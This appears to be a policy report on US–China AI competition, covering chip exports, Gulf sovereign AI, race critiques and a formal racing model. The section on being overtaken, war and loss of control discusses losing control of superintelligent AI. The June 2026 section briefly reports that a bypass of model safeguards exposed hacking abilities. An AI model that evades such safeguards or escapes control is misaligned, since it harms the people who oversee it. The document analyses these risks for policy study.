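An AI "stack" is the set of layers an AI service needs, from chips and data centres through cloud software to models and applications. In July 2025, on the day his administration published its AI plan, President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the whole American stack. He asked companies to form groups and offer foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The government would choose which packages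 to back with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

The officials behind this policy argue that technology choices are hard to reverse. A developer who switched from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's would have to rewrite much of their code, and a government that has trained its staff on one company's cloud will hesitate to switch. Each sale also helps fund the next generation of chips and models. If American companies hold back, Chinese suppliers will gain the customers and the influence over technical standards. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, made this case against tight controls on exports to friendly countries. Market share would also provide the "metric for winning" that his colleague Sriram Krishnan asked for that year.

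Some officials apply the same reasoning to China. When the administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its weaker H20 chip there in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to the American stack. Selling to China is much more contentious than selling to allies. Chinese companies can use American chips to train models that compete with American models abroad, so sales that help American chipmakers may hurt American model developers. Beijing also has good reason to help its own chipmakers no matter how many chips Nvidia sells. According to Y. Tony Yang, also of George Washington University, writing in Asia Times, Chinese chips took about 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia once held 90% or more. Yang blames the export controls for speeding up this shift, which is roughly what supporters of selling had predicted.

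### DeepSeek's users and open-weight downloads

Microsoft, which sells much of the American stack, also sees the United States and China competing to get their models adopted abroad. It estimates that in 2025 DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Its chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and Huawei and other Chinese firms promoted it through partnerships with African telecoms companies.

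These numbers are weaker evidence that foreigners prefer Chinese AI. American services are restricted in several of the countries where DeepSeek does best, so users there may have had few alternatives. Where people could easily get both, as in North America and Europe, few chose DeepSeek. For the African market, though, Microsoft's evidence supports the exporters' main worry, that a cheap, available product will beat a better one that people can't get.

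Downloads of open-weight models are the other popular indicator. Yang writes that Chinese models lead in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, and that developers there have built more new models on Chinese ones than on American ones. This is good evidence of what developers like to work with, but not of how much the models are used. A student who downloads a model and never opens it counts as much as a company that serves millions of customers with it, and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. The count also excludes closed models, which most of the leading American companies sell access to.

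It is unclear which country benefits when a company downloads a model. Airbnb uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer service. Alibaba gains a reputation and perhaps some influence over how developers build, while an American company gets a cheaper service. CSIS notes that many American firms now use Chinese models this way, so part of America's apparent success at diffusion depends on them.

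### If frontier AI changes everything at once

People who expect AI to automate its own development think all these indicators could soon be irrelevant. Electricity took decades to spread because factories had to be rebuilt around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to skip that stage by becoming a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could hire like a new employee. Such a worker could also do the tedious work of fitting AI into a firm's existing software. If that happens, the country with the best AI could quickly catch up with a rival that had spent years on diffusion.

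Software development offers some support for this. Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing site GitHub, found that AI agents accounted for 83,000 accepted code changes there in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Better models have also brought in users directly. Microsoft links South Korea's jump to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, which were far better in Korean than earlier models. Scores on a benchmark based on the country's university entrance exam rose from 16 to 75 and then to 100.

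Supporters of diffusion can reply that programming is an unusually easy case, because the work is already digital and a computer can test much of it. A hospital has to give an AI worker access to patient records, check what it does and answer for its mistakes. A factory needs new machines as well. Model quality also doesn't fully explain adoption, since Americans can use nearly all the same models as people in the UAE but are less than half as likely to do so. A lead at the frontier may also be too short to exploit if rivals can match a model within months but a workforce takes years to train.

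That reply works best for economic growth, which depends on what millions of firms do. Only a few companies would need to adopt automated AI research, and a cyberattack or a new missile defence might need only one government. Ding told the senators that his history is of little use in judging those cases.

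## The case against calling it a race

Critics of the race description make three claims: that it is inaccurate, that companies use it to get the policies they want, and that acting on it is dangerous. People can accept any one of these without the others, so someone who is certain that the United States and China are racing may still want them to stop.

### No finish line

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by the Cambridge AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the best-known case that "race" is an inaccurate description. He thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, but he denies that two governments are now competing to reach that point. Amadori and colleagues quote his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, while the stronger versions of the race story circulate almost only in the West.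 He does see a race to AGI, but "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

Dario Amodei's estimates are consistent with this view, since they put the leading American companies closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. If the most immediate pressure on OpenAI comes from Anthropic and Google, holding China back will do little to relieve it, and an American law that applied to all three companies would do more.

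Rendall and colleagues add that the two governments are not showing the extreme secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also take Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, also concluded that no race to AGI was under way, although some people already believed one had started.

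In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race had the Moon landing, but a country that builds a better AI system is ahead only until its rival builds a similar one, which they expect to happen quickly because AI knowledge leaks. To win permanently, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to disable its rival by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. Arbel and Tokson think officials who have this in mind should say so, since few voters would understand "winning the race" to mean a war of domination.

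Arbel and Tokson find the economic version of the race argument even less convincing. Social networks keep users partly because everyone else is there, but customers can switch between AI models fairly easily. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but would treat it like a lead in medicines or cars, where governments still weigh the benefits of being ahead against the harm an unregulated industry can do.

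Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest on self-improving AI, which proponents of the race rely on most. They expect diminishing returns, and they expect shortages of chips and electricity to give the rival time to catch up. They wrote in May 2026, before the speed-up that Amodei reported in September. A lead may still not last, but diminishing returns are no longer a safe assumption.

One reply is that a rivalry can be real without a finish line. The Cold War arms race had none, and neither superpower could safely ignore it. In a January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, one commentator doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage but still thinks both countries need to "win the AI future". This argument justifies competing, but not the most drastic policies, which make sense only if second place is worth almost nothing.

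### How companies have used the race in Washington

Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, has traced nearly a decade of lobbying. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned in the Senate about Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

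Defence contractors made a similar case for more spending. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Alexandr Wang, then its head, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read, "America Must Win the AI War."

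Companies have also used the argument against specific laws. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, the first American bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the White House's AI plan, and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

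Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind such campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country gives up safety rules now, wins the race, and plans to "tidy up later". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that a race is on and asks whether the sacrifice would work. He says it would need three things to be true:

- The extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
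- Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
- Being first adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. His evidence on the effects of rules comes largely from environmental regulation, where researchers have found that strict standards often encourage innovation and do little harm to competitiveness. AI may be different, because a few months of testing matter more when rivals are only a few months behind. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of organisations expected AI governance to help them use AI on a larger scale. The survey covers opinions about using AI, and frontier developers face other pressures.

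He is more persuasive on security. If the government stops testing models for help with biological weapons and stops screening orders for synthetic DNA, small groups of terrorists become more dangerous to Americans whichever country is ahead. China also regulates its developers. In 2023 it dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, but it kept compulsory security assessments and algorithm filings. Those requirements make it harder to argue that any American rule would give China the lead.

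A serious objection to regulation is that researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how they fail, so rules that delay those models also delay safety work. Abiri responds by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some genetic-engineering experiments agreed on precautions that matched the risk and then resumed their work. The conference is a good precedent for doing dangerous research under rules, but a weaker one for rivalry between states, because the biologists were not competing to build a weapon first.

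The companies could still be right about China despite this lobbying. Their motives are a reason to check their claims, and officials could check Altman's claim about a secret Chinese project. Self-interest also doesn't explain all of the race talk. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere, and the policies have sometimes hurt large companies. Abiri says export restrictions cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Nvidia opposes the controls and says America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic wants them tightened, also to beat China. Since people use the race to argue for both policies, it doesn't help in choosing between them.

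Transformer's account is also not independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, because much of the article is based on a paper that its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

### How talk of a race could start one

Even if the US and China are not in an AI race today, repeatedly saying that they are could start one. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. American officials announce a race, spend more and restrict exports. Chinese officials take this as a sign of hostile intent and increase their own spending, which Americans then cite as proof that they were right.

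Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

One anecdote can't show how strong the effect is, and American talk is not the only cause of the rivalry. China's State Council was already seeking a "first-mover advantage" in its 2017 plan. Trump and Xi also agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence in 2026 despite years of race talk, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credits the American lead with getting Beijing to talk. The prophecy argument depends only on Chinese leaders responding to what they think Americans want, whatever they themselves want from AI.

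Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that officials who expect superintelligence and officials who see AI as an important but ordinary technology may support the same policies without agreeing on what is at stake. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the leaders within each country had vastly different ideas of what the weapons could do.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would be a mistake even if China were willing to compete, because the United States might lose. They believe Beijing is not yet trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American sprint could prompt China to start competing and then overtake the United States.

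A race could also lead to war. Governments that automate their forces to keep up leave themselves less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might let AI make launch decisions, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. Because AI capability is hard to measure, both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had hacked its systems. A government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack before the advantage became decisive.

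Rendall and colleagues have doubts about such a preventive attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks on the rival's programme might fail, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a place where a war between the United States and China could begin.

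The danger they consider new is losing control of AI altogether. Developing AGI without regard for safety is faster than developing it safely, so a race favours the less careful side. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. When several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody. Some officials already accept more risk in exchange for speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an order on military AI, which Arbel and Tokson quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

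Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argues that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan depends on China not attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence. After that, China would have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to be able to disarm it with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to be willing to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

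### A model of racing teams

In 2013, long before today's models, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out mathematically how competition could wear away safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ. Every value is equally likely.
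2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

Enmity, written e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own.

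Suppose two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, turn out to have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of µ/(en), which is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, or complete safety. Cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning, but it would also risk ruining a victory the team already had an even chance of getting. At complete safety, the gain and the loss exactly balance, so neither team cuts.

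If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.6. The weaker team takes more risk because a team's low safety can harm it only if it wins, and the weaker team thinks it is less likely to win. It puts its chance at 60%, while the stronger team puts its own at 75%. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

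If both capabilities are public, the stronger team would risk losing if it kept its safety level at 0.75. Even at 0.5, its score would be only 1.0, and the weaker team could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2. So the stronger team lowers its level to 0.3, the gap between the two teams' capabilities divided by e. Its score is now 1.2, which the weaker team could match only by cutting its own safety level to zero. The stronger team wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

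The last column of the table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster with capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Under their formulas, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average risk from 33% to 19% when each of two teams knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when each knows both. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the average risk is 60% even if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% if each knows only its own or every team's.

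Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out much of what people argue about. It assumes that every team dislikes every other equally, although an American company presumably minds losing to another American company less than losing to the Chinese military. The teams choose once, so they cannot watch each other and respond. They cannot stop, negotiate or go to war, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The curse of information also has exceptions. If µ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 67% risk of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own.

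### Should anyone publish who is ahead?

Research groups and companies regularly publish rankings that compare American and Chinese models. In the model, such a ranking lets each team know every team's capability instead of only its own, which usually raises the risk when enmity is high. But the effect depends on the size of the gap. With enmity e = 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 becomes more careful if it learns that its rival is below 0.75, and less careful if it learns that its rival is above 0.75.

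People who learn that they are behind may also become reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, to test whether the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position mattered most. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Rankings could have the same effect because they always put somebody behind, though people in an experiment have much less to lose than a government or a company.

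There are still good reasons to publish rankings. Companies can already test each other's released models, so they learn little new from a public ranking. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore agreements.

This point matters more in later models, where competitors respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose their speed, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may settle into racing or into slowing down together, and either pattern can sustain itself. Faster safety research favours slowing down, but even very fast research does not rule out a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to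 maintain. That makes sense, because a firm that cannot see what its rival has built cannot tell whether the rival has slowed.

So information is most dangerous when competitors have no agreement, and most useful when they have or want one. Accuracy matters in both cases. A ranking that understates the gap gives the leader a reason to cut corners needlessly.

### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing can reply that all these dangers are reasons for both sides to stop, and that the United States can control only its own side. The Armstrong model gives them some support. In the example with public capabilities, suppose the stronger team alone raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.5. The weaker team then wins with a level just below 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 70% to just over 80%. If the stronger team chose complete safety, the weaker one could win with a level just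 below 0.7. The risk would fall to about 30%, but the stronger team would have given up the race. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster will not want either result.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race. Each side would suffer from the catastrophe no matter who caused it, so the loss counts equally against going ahead and against letting the rival go ahead. The loss therefore cancels out of the decision, and each side is left with the fear of coming second.

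That loss cancels out only if a country believes the danger will be much the same whether or not it joins the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. In its model, two countries can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough, that risk outweighs the benefit of winning, and self-interest could lead both countries to a moratorium.

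Less enmity would make such a deal easier. If both teams in the Armstrong example agreed to complete safety, the stronger one would still win, without a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the weaker team gains nothing from this because it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the weaker team's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the stronger team's from 0.6 to 1, so both have a reason to sign if each can check that the other is complying.

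Rendall and colleagues also recommend that the United States share what it learns about alignment even if China does not do the same, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI offers fewer techniques that improve safety without also advancing capabilities. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make them safer, but it also made ChatGPT possible.

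## How third countries are placed in the race: partners, swing states or dependents

A third country that wants advanced AI has to deal with the United States, China or both, because almost all the leading chips and models come from those two countries. Some analysts see the UAE and Saudi Arabia as partners that add to American computing power. Others see them as swing states that profit from hedging, which means keeping useful ties with both rivals to avoid depending on either. Sceptics see them as dependents that describe their purchases of American equipment as sovereignty.

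A country can be a partner, a swing state and a dependent at once. The UAE can host American data centres, adapt a Chinese model and still need US permission for its next shipment of chips. The disagreement over these labels is mostly about which country could refuse another's demands if their interests clashed.

### What Gulf governments say they want

Saudi Arabia wants to be the third-largest AI power, after the United States and China. Its finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, summed up the plan as "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data." The UAE's economy minister, Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, compared spending on AI to spending on defence and called AI a matter of sovereignty for every nation. Zalayat (2026) quotes both ministers in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies.

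Zalayat sees two further aims. Gulf rulers need new income to keep paying for a system in which citizens pay no tax, receive generous benefits and have little political say. They also want to give the United States a new reason to protect them. When Iran attacked Saudi oil facilities in 2019 and the United States did not respond, they concluded that oil no longer guaranteed their security. Data centres that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft depend on might guarantee it instead.

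The comparison with oil is imperfect because Saudi Arabia owns its oil and can pump more or less of it, while a data centre in Riyadh depends on Nvidia's chips, and often on an American company's models, to earn money. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* adds that the supply of compute has several chokepoints, so no country can control it the way oil exporters once controlled oil.

Gulf governments may have less to fear from automation than most governments. According to Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, migrants make up from 78% of private-sector workers in Oman to 99% in Qatar. If AI took over their work, many would have to leave, which would spare the host countries mass unemployment at the migrants' expense. However, many citizens have clerical government jobs, which AI also threatens.

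### What they have and what they lack

The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion, and AI companies are eager to raise money from them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic once objected on ethical grounds to working with undemocratic countries on AI. In a 2025 memo that Alexander quotes, he told staff that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that without this money "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, have since bought shares in Anthropic.

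Cheap electricity is the other big attraction. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia awarded a solar project at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour and a wind project at 1.3 cents, a record low for wind. The Gulf's heat offsets some of this advantage because data centres there need more cooling. They draw about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, against a world average of 1.54. Gulf electricity therefore has to be about 15% cheaper to match the power costs of an average data centre elsewhere.

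Besides land and fast permits, Gulf governments can offer developers freedom from local protests. In the United States, local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Alexander finds no such opposition in the Gulf, where governments subsidise household electricity and political protest is rare. The region's location also helps, because cables carrying about a fifth of the world's data pass through it. Being close to users in Asia and Africa matters for live translation, but not for training a model.

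The Gulf states don't make advanced chips and have no frontier developer. According to one index that Alexander cites, the UAE and Saudi Arabia together employ 1.1% of the world's AI workforce, which is a lot for their populations but few people in absolute terms. Zalayat warns that an industry reliant on foreign experts could lose them in a crisis.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that every government-backed model trained from scratch by countries other than the United States and China is far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

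Most of the computing capacity planned in the Gulf has also not been built yet. At the end of 2024 the region had about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built or under construction, mainly for ordinary cloud computing. Abu Dhabi now plans a five-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Saudi Arabia wants 6.6 gigawatts within a decade.

### Partners that extend American capacity

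The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for partnership. It argues that the United States cannot add electricity fast enough to meet demand from AI, but the Gulf can. The Gulf also has the money to build data centres, but it needs American chips. If Washington supplies them, the Gulf could become the world's third major centre of compute, running on American technology and selling to markets in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. The institute calls this a "force multiplier for US AI capacity" and thinks the Gulf could account for 5 to 10% of new AI chips worldwide over the next decade.

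The institute also sees a reason to hurry, because China cannot yet make and export enough advanced chips to fill a data centre of several gigawatts but might be able to in a few years. It therefore wants a formal agreement in which the Gulf states supply energy and capital and the United States guarantees access to chips.

As part of an agreement between the UAE and India in February 2026, G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras (Joshi, 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). Emirati money will pay for it, and Indian law will govern the data. Such projects do not always go ahead. Alexander reports that a data centre G42 and Microsoft announced for Kenya in 2024 appears to be on hold.

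The case for partnership depends on whether electricity or chips are scarcer. If chips are sitting unused in Virginia for lack of power, sending them to Abu Dhabi increases the computing power in use. If there are too few chips, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for an American data centre. Researchers at CNAS described chip production in 2026 as "a binding constraint", which weakens the case for now. The benefit to the United States also depends on who uses the chips. Those that OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi help an American developer, while those that an Emirati ministry uses help American sales.

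Even the Middle East Institute says that relying only on foreign partners would create "unacceptable strategic risk", and it recommends that the United States also build at home.

### Swing states that gain by hedging

Zalayat thinks the Gulf states lean towards American technology but still hedge, for two reasons. A future US president could cut off their chips, and Chinese equipment and services are often tens of percent cheaper and usually come without conditions about human rights or military use.

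There is plenty of evidence that the Gulf states hedge. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in both Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and France's Mistral. Another Abu Dhabi fund invested in the Chinese developer MiniMax in January 2026. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university built with G42 and Cerebras on top of Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Arabia buys American chips while keeping Huawei equipment in its 5G network.

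It is less clear how much leverage this gives them. A good test is whether Gulf states get their way when Washington objects, and Alexander's account includes one case on each side. The United States pressed Gulf governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, and made this a condition for selling F-35 fighter jets to the UAE. Several used Chinese equipment anyway. But in late 2023 G42 decided to cut its Chinese ties, and it later removed Huawei hardware from its data centres and sold its Chinese investments.

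Alexander's explanation is that Chinese 5G equipment was cheaper than the alternatives and about as good, whereas American AI technology was well ahead. So a Gulf state can resist Washington when China offers an acceptable substitute. If Chinese chips improve, the same governments could demand more from Washington even if they were no richer.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia also weaken their position by competing with each other. They have often coordinated oil production through OPEC, but they are building separate AI infrastructure and negotiating separately for chips.

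"Swing state" may be too strong, because it implies that the Gulf states could tip the balance between the United States and China. Their cheap electricity is worth less to China than to the United States, since China added the equivalent of the entire American grid in a decade, according to the Middle East Institute. If the Gulf states changed sides, China would mainly gain money, customers and perhaps access to the American chips already there. That would be a serious loss for Washington, but China would still have to make most of its own advanced chips.

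### Dependents with "sovereign" data centres

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the chips, data centres, models or data that its AI depends on. By June 2026, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) listed 184 government-backed projects of this kind in 67 countries outside the United States and China. The UAE and Japan accounted for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, although the figures mix announced plans with money already spent.

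CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* contains the best-known statement of the dependence argument. The paper argues that when governments build national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies, then fill them with American hardware, this "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". More than three-fifths of the sovereign AI projects it covers have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

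Abu Dhabi's government, for example, sponsors the $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud and keeps its sensitive data inside the emirate. Oracle runs the cloud service on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

What a foreign government could do about such a project depends on the layer:

| What a Gulf state needs | Main suppliers | What a foreign government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designers, above all Nvidia | Refuse licences for more; installed chips would keep running |
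| Cloud services | American companies, often in local data centres | Demand stored data through American courts |
| Closed frontier models | American developers | Cut off access within days |
| Open-weight models | American, Chinese and French developers, plus some local ones | Block future releases; saved copies would keep running |

The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand records from American companies even if the servers are abroad. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that these records include the questions people ask an AI system. A national oil company that uses AI to plan its trading could reveal its production forecasts, and a ministry could reveal which emergencies it is preparing for.

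The policy analyst Anton Leicht is even more pessimistic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that countries without a frontier developer will suffer AI's disruption but receive few of its gains. He thinks pursuing sovereignty leaves them on a "permanent periphery" and that they should concentrate on governing how people use AI.

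The Gulf states are a partial exception, because they own part of the industry. Alexander estimates that Gulf investors' holdings in the major AI companies are worth tens of billions of dollars. If AI makes those companies far more valuable, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh will share in the profits, but their minority stakes do not allow them to make the American government issue a licence.

Leicht's description fits Egypt better. Egypt entered the CNAS index only in 2026, and it has built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Middle East Institute suggests that the Gulf states could recruit engineers from Egypt and sell it computing power. Egypt would then depend on Gulf data centres, which would depend on American chips.

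Joshi takes a middle view. She argues that the UAE has replaced its reliance on Beijing with reliance on Washington, but has gained bargaining power by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms. She recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds up the parts of AI it can control and spreads its remaining dependence among several partners.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

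A US licensing requirement soon tested the dependence argument in practice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

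The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners from the order on Mythos, the more specialised model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). International users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The order reportedly followed the discovery of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and expose their hacking abilities.

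Users abroad, including governments allied with the United States, had lost access to the models without warning. France's president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main foreign reaction as concern about an American "kill switch" rather than about what the models could do.

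For closed models, the episode strongly supports the dependence argument. Allies were not exempt at first, and Qatar and Abu Dhabi lost access even though they were shareholders in Anthropic. A local data centre would not have helped, because customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost access too.

The episode is weaker evidence about the other layers. It did not stop any chips from working, and a ministry running an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept using it. The order also cut off American users and harmed an American company, which may discourage long withdrawals but did not prevent this one.

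Open-weight models are therefore the obvious fallback, but they also carry political risks. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies and enough computing power to run them. They estimate that such a system would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Building one is a more realistic goal for a country like Egypt than training a frontier model.

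### The war with Iran

Alexander finished an optimistic paper on the Gulf's AI prospects days before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. He added a section on the war because Iran had begun to attack data centres.

On 1 March Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the UAE. Alexander writes that one facility was hit directly and that nearby strikes disrupted a second in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) counts two direct hits in the UAE and damage in Bahrain. This count is probably right, because it cites the Guardian and a trade-press report that Amazon had confirmed both hits.

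The strikes impaired two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the UAE and caused outages at banks and payment companies. Cloud companies spread their services over several sites to keep them running if one fails, but that is little protection against an enemy who attacks two at once. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Iran justified the attacks by saying that the US military used Amazon's systems for intelligence. In April it threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, the part of the Abu Dhabi campus meant for OpenAI. Clancy and Naugle report that it did not carry out the threat.

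Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, recalls that Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis had already warned in the Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical data centres. But a former State Department official told The National (2026) that the discussions he attended rarely dealt with physical attack. He added that the United States has few good ways to protect its own privately owned data centres either. His point is fair for drones in general, but data centres in Virginia, unlike those in the Gulf, are out of range of Iranian drones.

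Companies can reduce the danger from Iranian attacks by adding air defences or building underground, which would also help with cooling. Saudi Arabia can put data centres far from Iran on its Red Sea coast, where it already plans a 1.5-gigawatt site. The UAE is too small to have that option. *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026) argues against moving AI work out of the region.

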